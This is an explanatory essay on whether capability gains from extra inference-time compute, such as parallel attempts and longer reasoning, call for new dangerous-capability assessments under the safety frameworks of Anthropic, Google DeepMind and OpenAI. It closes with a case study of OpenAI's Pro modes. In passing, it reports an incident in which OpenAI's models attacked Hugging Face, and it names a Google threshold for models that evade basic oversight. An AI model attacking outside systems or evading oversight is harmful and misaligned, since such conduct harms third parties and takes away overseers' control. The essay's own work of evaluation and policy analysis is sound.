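# Do capability gains from extra inference-time compute require a new safety assessment?

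## How a model becomes more capable without being retrained

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation its developer used to train it. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is every later use of those weights, and it can take a little computation or a lot. The same model may answer at once, reason for an hour first, or attempt a task many times and submit the best result. On mathematics, programming and other multi-step work, using more computation often produces markedly better answers.

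Large developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before releasing them. Their published policies, called safety frameworks, set out which capabilities they test for, when they test, and how they respond to the results. After release, a developer can raise a model's performance by using more compute at inference, without changing the weights it tested. Whether such a gain calls for a new assessment depends partly on what produced it.

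### Longer reasoning, parallel attempts and scaffolds

A language model writes its output one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. A chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer, and each step can build on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), the post that introduced the o1 model, plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against training compute in one chart and test-time compute, the compute used to produce answers, in another. Accuracy rose smoothly in both charts, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute.

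Many products now offer this choice as a reasoning setting, which controls how long the same model reasons before it answers. In some of them, reasoning can't be turned off. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons, with "high" as its default effort. More reasoning does not help everywhere. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that the gains varied by task and shrank as problems got harder, and that an unusually long output was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling.

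Reasoning in a single chain is also slow, since each step must wait for the previous one to end. Parallel test-time compute avoids this wait by running several attempts at a task at once, then selecting or combining the results. *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 set of lecture slides by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, says that parallel methods have lower latency but use compute less efficiently. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic on the selection methods its researchers tried: a majority vote, a second copy of the model that checks the work, and a learned scoring function. OpenAI reports that on the 2024 AIME problems, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

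A scaffold is software around a model that organises its calls, tools, memory and attempts. It might let the model search a code repository, edit files, run the tests and keep notes on what has failed. Scaffolds extend the time over which a model can work usefully. According to Noam Brown, o1 worked over seconds, its successor o3 over minutes, and the scaffolds of 2026 over days or weeks. Scaffolds also combine easily with parallel attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, in a software-repair scaffold on real bug reports from GitHub. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each bug, and the repositories' own tests to pick out the working repairs, it fixed 56%. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%.

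None of these techniques requires changing the model's weights, but products often combine them with further training. For example, OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) therefore do not count o1's training as inference scaling.

Gains from training and inference are easier to separate in OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. OpenAI made the contest model by training o1 further on programming. Under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points using a selection strategy, and would have averaged 156 with submissions picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line. The entire gain from 156 to 362 came from inference,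 because the model itself did not change.

Gains from extra inference-time compute can also be trained into a model's weights. In a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post of January 2025, the essayist Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for the next one. A learned scoring function also has its own weights, so a product can contain a newly trained part even when its main model is unchanged. For products such as OpenAI's Pro models or Google's Deep Think, outsiders depend on the company to tell them whether a gain involved new training or only more compute at inference.

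### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer whenever one appears. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a system has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt (p = 0.05) and makes 32 attempts (k = 32), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. Repeated attempts can therefore turn a task the system rarely completes into one it usually completes. They don't help when p = 0. Brown and colleagues ran small Pythia models 10,000 times on each of a set of competitive programming problems and did not get one correct solution.

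Real gains fall short of the formula, first because some problems are harder than others. If a model's average success rate is 5% because it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, 32 attempts at each problem leave the score at 5%. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved the average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A failed attempt is therefore evidence that the next one will fail too. Adding a second model gives limited help because different models tend to get stuck on the same problems.

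Then someone or something has to pick the right answer. Iyengar writes the success of the whole system as the probability that a correct attempt exists, multiplied by the probability that the selector picks it. For a checker that accepts or rejects each attempt, with the system submitting one accepted attempt at random, he derives an exact formula. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that an attempt is accepted at all. Success after k attempts is then

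(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k),

which can never exceed a / s however large k becomes. For p = 5%, and a checker that accepts every correct answer but also lets some wrong ones through, the formula gives these values:

| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Success with 32 attempts | Ceiling with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 100% |
| 1% | 72% | 84% |
| 5% | 49% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |

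Even a checker that passes only one wrong answer in twenty removes two fifths of the expected success. Adding more checkers only partly solves this. In the data Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar limit in programming, where weaker models produced more code that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by a much stronger one, however many attempts it made.

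Majority voting needs no checker. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic example with Minerva, a Google model built by training an existing model further on mathematical text. That training raised the largest version's score on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, from 8.8% to 33.6%. Sampling 64 answers per problem and taking the most common one raised it to 50.3% without changing the weights. A version with less than an eighth of the parameters reached 43.4% by a vote over 256 answers, well above the largest version's score on a single attempt. Newer models score much higher (o1 got 94.8% on MATH in one attempt in 2024), but majority voting still works the same way.

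Voting works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so the wrong answers usually differ from each other. It fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Its gains also level off early. On MATH, 64 samples per problem gave Minerva 97% of the accuracy it reached with many more. Brown and colleagues found that with 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the MATH problems they tested, but the best of their voting and scoring methods picked a correct one for about 41%.

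Taking a vote among a model's answers will seldom produce the right one if the model solves the task only one time in twenty. A reliable checker can pick out the correct answer even when it is rare. Which dangers grow with the number of attempts therefore depends partly on how easily an attacker can check the results. An attacker can test exploit code by running it against a copy of the target, but nobody has a comparably quick test for the design of a new pathogen.

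### What a pre-release safety assessment contains

The assessment usually begins with dangerous-capability tests, which measure how far a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by finding software vulnerabilities or planning work with a pathogen. The developer compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. An authorized person then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with which protections. Finally, the developer publishes a system card or model card, a document that describes the tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI followed this sequence for o1 in 2024, testing the model before deployment under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and publishing the detailed results in a system card.

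A test of this kind is supposed to show what a model could do for a skilled user, so a poor score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a good one. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes better prompts, better scaffolds and a larger inference budget, which is the limit on tokens, money or time that a system may spend on one task. Even specialists can fall short. Stein-Perlman (2024) reported in *OpenAI o1* that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had access to o1 before its release but could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities in the time it had.

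When a model improves at inference after release, the developer faces three separate decisions: whether to test again, whether to publish again, and whether to reconsider the release itself. A company may rerun its tests and publish nothing. It may publish a new card that relies on a proxy result, which is a test result for one configuration used to represent another that wasn't tested. It may also restrict a new mode to vetted customers based on old results alone. A policy or law can contain a reassessment trigger, a condition that makes a new assessment due, without specifying which of these steps the developer must take.

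### A new mode on old weights

Suppose a developer tests a model, judges it to be below every capability threshold, releases it and publishes a model card. Some months later, the developer adds a mode for its highest-paying subscribers that runs 32 parallel attempts at each request with the same model weights, and a selector returns the best result. Scores on hard benchmarks clearly rise. This is similar to real products. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026) that a GPT-6 Pro feature, introduced on October 16, lets subscribers send one request to several agents at once.

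One view is that a good assessment of the weights already covers the new mode. Testers were meant to find out what the model could do with strong elicitation, and repeated attempts are one of the oldest elicitation methods. Any customer who could program could have sent the same request 32 times on the day of release and taken the most common answer. On this view, the mode packages a capability that customers already had, and reassessing every such package would take up testers' time that would be better spent on the next model. If the mode's capabilities did come as a surprise, that would mean the first assessment was inadequate, and the remedy would be better elicitation before release.

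The opposing view is based on the fact that people use a deployed system, not the weights alone. The selector is a new component of that system, and the arithmetic above shows that it can determine whether 32 attempts give an 81% or a 21% chance of success. The developer may also be able to build a better selector than its customers can. For instance, OpenAI showed users of o1 only a summary of the model's reasoning, so an outsider could not have ranked attempts by their full working. A mode that anyone can switch on also reaches people who would never have written the software themselves. Readers can learn little about these effects from a card that reports the results of single attempts.

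Much of the disagreement depends on how many attempts the testers allowed in the first assessment and how well they selected among them. If they gave the model 32 tries at each dangerous task, with a selector as good as the new mode's, and it stayed well below the thresholds, a second round of tests would probably add little. If they allowed only one try, they still don't know how well the new mode would perform. Even in the first case, the developer would have to decide whether to mention the mode in the public card.

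## What developers' safety frameworks say about when to assess again

Three safety frameworks are relevant to a release like the 32-attempt mode: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company has revised its framework, including the rules on when to test again, so the version in force on the day of a release matters.

### Testing at intervals, with a margin

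Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and version 1.0 of Google's framework in May 2024. All three companies required new tests after a model's effective compute grew by a set amount. Effective compute measures the computation spent on training but also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic and Google also set a time limit, because a model can improve after its main training through better elicitation and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

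| Framework | Growth in effective compute that makes tests due | Other condition that makes tests due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | more than 2 times | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and elicitation progress |

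A model tested at intervals can pass one round and cross a capability threshold before the next. Developers usually address this with a safety buffer. They set a warning level far enough below the threshold that a model which just misses the warning level cannot reach the threshold before its next test. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold buffer. A model that narrowly passed could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute and still fall short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

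The argument works only if the developer can limit, or at least predict, how much a model improves between tests. During training, the developer can use the amount of computation spent as a guide. A new inference mode, however, can raise performance on the day it is switched on. Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a 50% success rate on some set of dangerous tasks, with a warning level at 20%. Its model succeeds on 5% of single attempts, below both levels. By the earlier arithmetic, 32 attempts with a perfect checker raise the success rate to 81%, above both levels, without any growth in effective compute. With a checker that accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, the rate is 21%, just above the warning level.

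Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than its capability thresholds, so the buffer between them may be thin for a jump of that size.

A developer can protect the buffer by testing again whenever it adds such a mode. It can also use so much inference compute in the first round that no later product is likely to do much better. The second approach is cheaper over a model's lifetime, but it requires guessing about future products and deciding how much compute is enough.

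### Anthropic: from a clock to a reporting cycle

Anthropic's October 2024 policy distinguished a quick preliminary assessment from a comprehensive one. It required the comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed in full. A model counted as notably more capable if either of two conditions held. The first was a gain on automated tests in risk-relevant subjects equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute. The second was six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, which Anthropic counted in calendar time because it had no better way to measure it.

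Whether this policy requires a new full assessment for the 32-attempt mode depends mostly on when the developer adds it. If the developer adds it three months after the last full assessment, the time limit has not passed, so a new assessment is required only if the mode meets the first condition. A large gain from parallel attempts could in principle meet that condition, but only if someone runs the automated tests in the new mode. If the developer adds the mode after seven months, a full assessment is due regardless of how the mode affects scores.

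The six-month interval was crude because it applied regardless of how much elicitation had improved. Its clear advantage over the rules that replaced it was that the company had to test even if nobody there had judged a gain to be important.

Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, moved away from these triggers. Anthropic now relies on Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models. It committed to publishing these every three to six months. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic has said that it will seek outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions, while Google has not said when or how it would involve outside experts.

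A reporting cycle is a better guide to when to publish than to when to test. If the developer in the example followed Anthropic's current approach, its next report could cover the 32-attempt mode within months, but customers might already have used the mode for weeks by then. The developer would have to judge whether to test the new mode for dangerous capabilities before release.

### Google: two versions of the trigger

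Google DeepMind's web page *Our approach to safety* lists four versions of Google's framework, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The last two, versions 3.0 and 3.1, no longer give a multiple of compute or a number of months for when to assess again. Under both, Google assesses a new frontier model for its first external release, and later versions of that model only if they have improved enough.

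Google DeepMind changed its conditions for reassessing a model between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.0 (2025) committed the company to a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because such a change might undermine the case that the model's risks were acceptable. Version 3.1 makes that reason a second condition. It requires a further full assessment, called a critical capability assessment, only if performance has materially increased and the company believes that the increase could materially undermine the case for accepting the risk.

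This trigger is narrower on paper, but the practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because version 3.0 already let Google skip any step of a new assessment where the earlier one was still appropriate. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and another covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. These added thresholds make it more likely that a given capability gain will carry a model across one of them.

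Google DeepMind decides whether a gain is material by running a "material capability change assessment". It covers general benchmark scores and facts such as the model's size and origin, and it may include lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Some light check of this kind is necessary because Google's example of a material increase is a model reaching a threshold that its predecessor had not reached, and a company can hardly know that without testing.

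The check can miss a gain from extra inference-time compute because of its timing. Google typically carries it out when a run of post-training ends, the stage after the main training run in which a developer refines a model's behaviour and skills. The 32-attempt mode involves no such run, so the usual routine would not prompt the check, though the word "typically" leaves Google free to run it anyway.

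Google also treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities stem mainly from one foundational training run. A mode built on old weights would therefore not get the automatic assessment that a new model gets. It is unclear whether such a mode even counts as a new version, because Google does not define "version". Google's glossary refers to checkpoints, which are saved states of a model's weights, and to versions that come from the same training. Changing how many times the product calls the model fits neither description well.

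In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind sought to test models with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that its tests would also cover the systems people were likely to build with them. In version 3.1, it added inference compute to that list. Google DeepMind therefore acknowledges that the amount of inference compute affects what a test will find, but it does not name an increase as a reason to test again.

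These two positions are consistent if the first assessment already covered the systems that people would probably build. Google could also point out that "material increases in performance" covers gains from any cause, so it did not need to name extra inference compute. But the company only "seeks to" apply an "appropriate" amount, and gives no number of attempts, tokens or dollars. If its testers allowed four attempts at each task and a later product makes 32, the trigger does not require anyone to compare the two figures.

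Under version 3.0, the model in the running example needs a new risk assessment if the mode counts as a later version of it, because its benchmark scores have clearly risen. Version 3.0 was in force in February 2026, when Google maintained that a release of its Deep Think mode required no assessment. Version 3.1 leaves the matter to judgement. The example model was below every threshold, which was enough to make its risk acceptable under Google's rules. The company would therefore have to ask whether the gain from 32 attempts could lift the model over a threshold. It would need to do a full assessment if the model had been close to a threshold, but not if it had been far below.

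The framework does not specify who would make that decision, and the GovAI review criticises version 3.1 for leaving out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. If Google found that the mode had taken the model over a threshold for misuse, it would have to review the safeguards before release. Google aims to inform government authorities when a model has reached a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but the framework's section on disclosures does not commit it to publishing a new model card when a released model improves.

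One of Google's thresholds largely avoids the problem. A model reaches the first level for accelerating AI research when its use has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates. Google can judge this partly from the pace of its own research, which will already reflect whatever inference compute its researchers used. Companies would not want to wait for evidence from real-world use before judging whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

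### OpenAI: which deployments count

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, says that advances in reasoning let the company release better models more often, with less training than before. Perhaps for that reason, OpenAI made deployment the trigger for applying the framework. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks at that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that describes the protections around a model and how well they work. Test results go in a separate Capabilities Report.

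OpenAI's four examples of covered deployments are frontier models that it plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes in the deployment conditions of an existing model. The 32-attempt mode fits the last example best. Significant new features can count as such a change, even without new training, if they make the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides whether unclear cases are covered.

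Of the texts in force in 2026, this one most clearly covers a new mode that runs on old weights. The running example would still require judgement, because the Safety Advisory Group would have to decide whether 32 attempts could plausibly bring the model to a threshold, and whether the old Capabilities Report still describes the product. The answer to the second question depends largely on how many attempts the original testers allowed.

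OpenAI's rules on testing make it more likely that the old report still applies. The company aims to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of a model, using the highest-capability system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. But the tests cover only the settings and scaffolds that exist at the time, and OpenAI itself treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations as needed, but that passage does not commit it to rerunning the improved tests on models already in use.

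If the mode is covered, OpenAI runs its automated evaluations and compiles a new Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study. If the model has crossed one, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. The company's promise to publish results covers only "major deployments", so it could test and approve the mode without telling the public.

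The trigger becomes weaker as models become more dangerous. OpenAI has two thresholds in each area of risk, High and Critical. Suppose a model already rated High in cybersecurity, with safeguards to match, gains a mode that doubles its success rate on hacking tasks. Unless the mode has a plausible chance of reaching Critical, there is no unaddressed threshold for it to reach. A model already at Critical has no higher threshold in that area. The company would have to rely on the other part of its test, whether the new mode has made the existing reports inapplicable.

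OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets a separate trigger for reassessment. It explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, according to the announcement (OpenAI, 2026). For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to completing a new risk assessment and updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a serious incident, and new uses or integrations that materially increase risk.

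The 32-attempt mode doesn't fit the post-training example but could fit the one about integrations. Even if nobody noticed a trigger, OpenAI would have to consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It would not have to update the report if the model's capabilities had not materially changed, if it planned to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considered the model similarly safe or safer. The exception for upcoming releases could apply often at a company that releases models frequently.

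### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. The announcement followed an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

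On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* and linked to its April 2025 announcement as the source of the threshold. On 5 November, it gave a second model the same rating, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version, with its rule on covered deployments, still applies.

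OpenAI's publications in the meantime have dealt more with training than with inference. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. If the rewrite makes this documentation requirement its main checkpoint, a mode that needs no training run will not trigger it.

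A proposal from OpenAI's leaders goes further in the same direction. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws partly on TechCrunch, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. As the basis for those levels they favour perplexity, used together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

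exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Such a measure is attractive because it gives one number for general progress in training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their values with one another and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It misses them because its formula contains only the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed text, which stay the same however long the model later reasons and however many attempts it makes. The 32-attempt mode would therefore have the same perplexity as the model had at its first release, and only the other evaluations could detect the gain.

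## OpenAI's Pro models and the use of proxy results

Since December 2024, OpenAI has sold several modes that resemble the 32-attempt example, usually under the name Pro. A Pro mode uses more inference-time compute on each request than the ordinary model, and customers pay more for it. For each one, OpenAI had to decide whether its tests of the ordinary model, here called the base setting, could also count for Pro. Its decisions and the amount of explanation it gave have varied between releases.

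### o1 pro, deep research and o3-pro

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, together with o1 pro mode, which used more compute per answer and came with a $200-a-month subscription. Critics soon complained that the o1 system card did not describe the system customers were getting. OpenAI had run its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final checkpoint and judged that later post-training was too minor to change the results. The results were therefore a proxy even for ordinary o1, and a less direct one for o1 pro mode because of its extra compute.

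OpenAI released deep research, a product that browses the web for many minutes and then writes a report, to subscribers on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. OpenAI could not rely on an earlier card, because deep research ran on a version of o3 with extra training for browsing and data analysis, and o3 itself was not released until April. OpenAI may have finished its tests before the launch, but outsiders could not check the results until the card was published. The card also could not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the extra training and the browsing were new too.

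In June 2025, OpenAI announced that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3. Only the amount of inference changed. OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details and published no separate results for o3-pro.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI until he left in 2024, objected. He pointed out that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would have been similar and its staff had other launches to prepare, it should have said so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new system cards at length, also wanted to see o3-pro's test results on the charts. OpenAI's cards are full of such results, and o3-pro's were presumably different from o3's.

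OpenAI could have met Brundage's request with a paragraph, but Mowshowitz's would have required new tests. The announcement met neither request. It stated a fact about the weights without explaining why that fact was enough.

### "Strong proxies" in the GPT-5 card

OpenAI gave the missing reasoning two months later, in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. It described gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI therefore regarded the safety results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun those tests.

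OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran its biological tests on Pro as well. OpenAI said it did so because parallel compute can raise scores on some tests and because the base model was already near the High threshold. A model at that threshold could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

Together, the two reasons imply a rule. Let b be the base model's score, T the score that marks the threshold, and g the largest gain that the Pro setting could plausibly add. Pro needs its own test when

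b < T ≤ b + g.

If b + g is below T, Pro stays under the threshold. If b is at or above T, the model needs the stronger safeguards anyway. The rule is sensible, but it depends on g, and the only good way to estimate g is to run at least some tests on Pro. The rule also covers only one threshold at a time, so a model already rated High needs the same comparison with the Critical threshold.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice enough to meet that threshold. This made the proxy's accuracy much less important, because a developer that applies the stronger safeguards early doesn't need to know exactly which setting reaches the threshold.

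### Two Pro models without published safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. The GPT-5.4 system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, the base setting, but the launch announcement included Pro's scores on several capability benchmarks. Two outside researchers published a critique that month, arguing that OpenAI had released what was probably the best system in the world for some risky tasks without any public safety tests.

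The researchers had noticed the gap by accident while evaluating another company's model. The AI assistant running their tests called GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biological research skills. The mistake cost about $6,000. On Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench that tests interpretation of scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. Opus 4.6 did not come out until 5 February 2026, so the researchers guessed that for about two months the strongest system for some dual-use biology tasks (useful for both research and weapons) had no published safety results.

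The Fig-QA score is weak evidence of danger, because reading a figure is far from making a pathogen. Measuring how much the Pro setting contributed would require running GPT-5.2 Thinking on the same questions under the same conditions. The researchers considered it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI screens its products with classifiers, separate models that detect dangerous content. They were mainly concerned that no safety scores had been published for the strongest systems, since people rely on those scores to judge how close AI systems are to posing serious risks.

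The researchers corrected their post after readers pointed them to OpenAI's statements about o3-pro and GPT-5. They acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, that others had criticised it before, and that Pro was probably a scaffold around the Thinking model. They also accepted that they should perhaps have called GPT-5.4 Pro the strongest "system" rather than "model", though they weren't sure the difference mattered for catastrophic misuse.

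The researchers did not withdraw their recommendations. OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 card that parallel compute could matter near a threshold. Outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 called for the same exception, or whether OpenAI had tested GPT-5.4 Pro and kept the results private. The researchers proposed that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation run quick safety tests on leading models after release. Their own $6,000 mistake suggests why they saw cost as the main obstacle.

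Unlike OpenAI's testers, such a team would also have to use the product as customers do, with the refusals left in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a later model scores 63% on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but 90% if each refusal counts as a correct answer. An outside team that saw only the lower figure could badly underestimate the model. Independent tests after release would still provide results to publish, and they could reveal a large jump between the base setting and Pro if the team tested both.

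### The tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5.5 Pro

The next system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026), was much more informative. OpenAI again "generally" treated the base results as strong proxies for Pro, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards they required. Closeness to a threshold was no longer the only stated reason for separate testing.

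Most of the Pro results it reported come from biology:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level that would raise concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in the laboratory | below 80% | below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| General biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | 30 points above GPT-5.4 |
| Picking out the protein that binds to a target | 3.46% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
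| Designing DNA to attract certain proteins | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80% |

In the first row, Pro scored above the 80% mark and the base model scored just below it. The questions cover knowledge that people normally pick up only by working in the field, and the mark is the score a panel of experts gets when their most common answer to each question is counted. OpenAI mentioned Pro's score in a single sentence and left it off the chart. OpenAI later put the number of questions at 60, which means Pro got 49 right, one more than the 80% mark. That margin is far too small to show that Pro is a better laboratory adviser than the experts, but the result does show that Pro can score above a threshold that the base model narrowly misses.

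Pro's result had no practical effect because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology and had applied the matching safeguards. If the model had still been rated below High and this test had been decisive, the base result would have supported weaker safeguards than Pro's result.

Turning on Pro raised the biochemistry score about five times as much as moving to a new model did. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4, and Pro added another 6.94. OpenAI described GPT-5.5's improvement over its predecessor as modest, which was true of the base setting. Pro's total gain over GPT-5.4 was 8.29 points, still well short of the 30 percentage points that OpenAI had set in advance as grounds for further investigation. The gain was 27% of GPT-5.4's score, so it would also have fallen just short if the limit had been a 30% relative increase.

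The last two rows favour OpenAI's position. OpenAI used both tests to look for signs of the more advanced design skills associated with its Critical level, and Pro scored far below both thresholds. The DNA result is especially useful because it shows the limits of repeated attempts. The base model beat a freely available design method on 13.82% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, always picking the best of three independent attempts would have raised that to 36%, but Pro reached only 16.5%. Either Pro did not select its good designs, or the model kept failing on the same tasks.

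Pro appears less often in the cybersecurity results. On CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both did slightly better than earlier models. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, a model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI did not run Pro on these challenges because the base model had already saturated them.

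This is a good reason to save money on the capture-the-flag test, but it is weak evidence that Pro is no more capable than the base model, because a test can't measure improvement once a model gets nearly everything right. Harder tests were available. GPT-5.5 completed 14 attacks on a set of 15 simulated networks, and in a separate evaluation called VulnLMP, OpenAI had it look for new vulnerabilities in widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI reported those results for the base model, though it gave that model a great deal of compute. In VulnLMP, the model pursued many lines of investigation in parallel over several days, and an independent checking system verified its findings. The model produced credible leads but no complete working exploit.

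The written results for AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, include no Pro scores. In one of these tests, models had one attempt at each of 20 technical problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects by at least a day, and the best of the three models compared solved 5.8%. A Pro result would have been useful here, since an engineer can often check a diagnosis by applying the fix. OpenAI had other evidence that GPT-5.5 was well below High in this area, including weak results on long debugging tasks, so the missing score probably didn't affect the model's rating.

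### After GPT-5.5: ultra, Astra and dots

From mid-2026, the name Pro became a less reliable guide to where parallel compute begins. Zvi observed in *GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 came in three levels (Pro, Thinking and Instant), while GPT-5.6 came in three sizes (Sol, Terra and Luna). OpenAI now also offered parallel work as a setting called "ultra", which it described as coordinating four agents at once by default and using more tokens to get stronger results. It described another setting, "max", as giving GPT-5.6 more time to reason.

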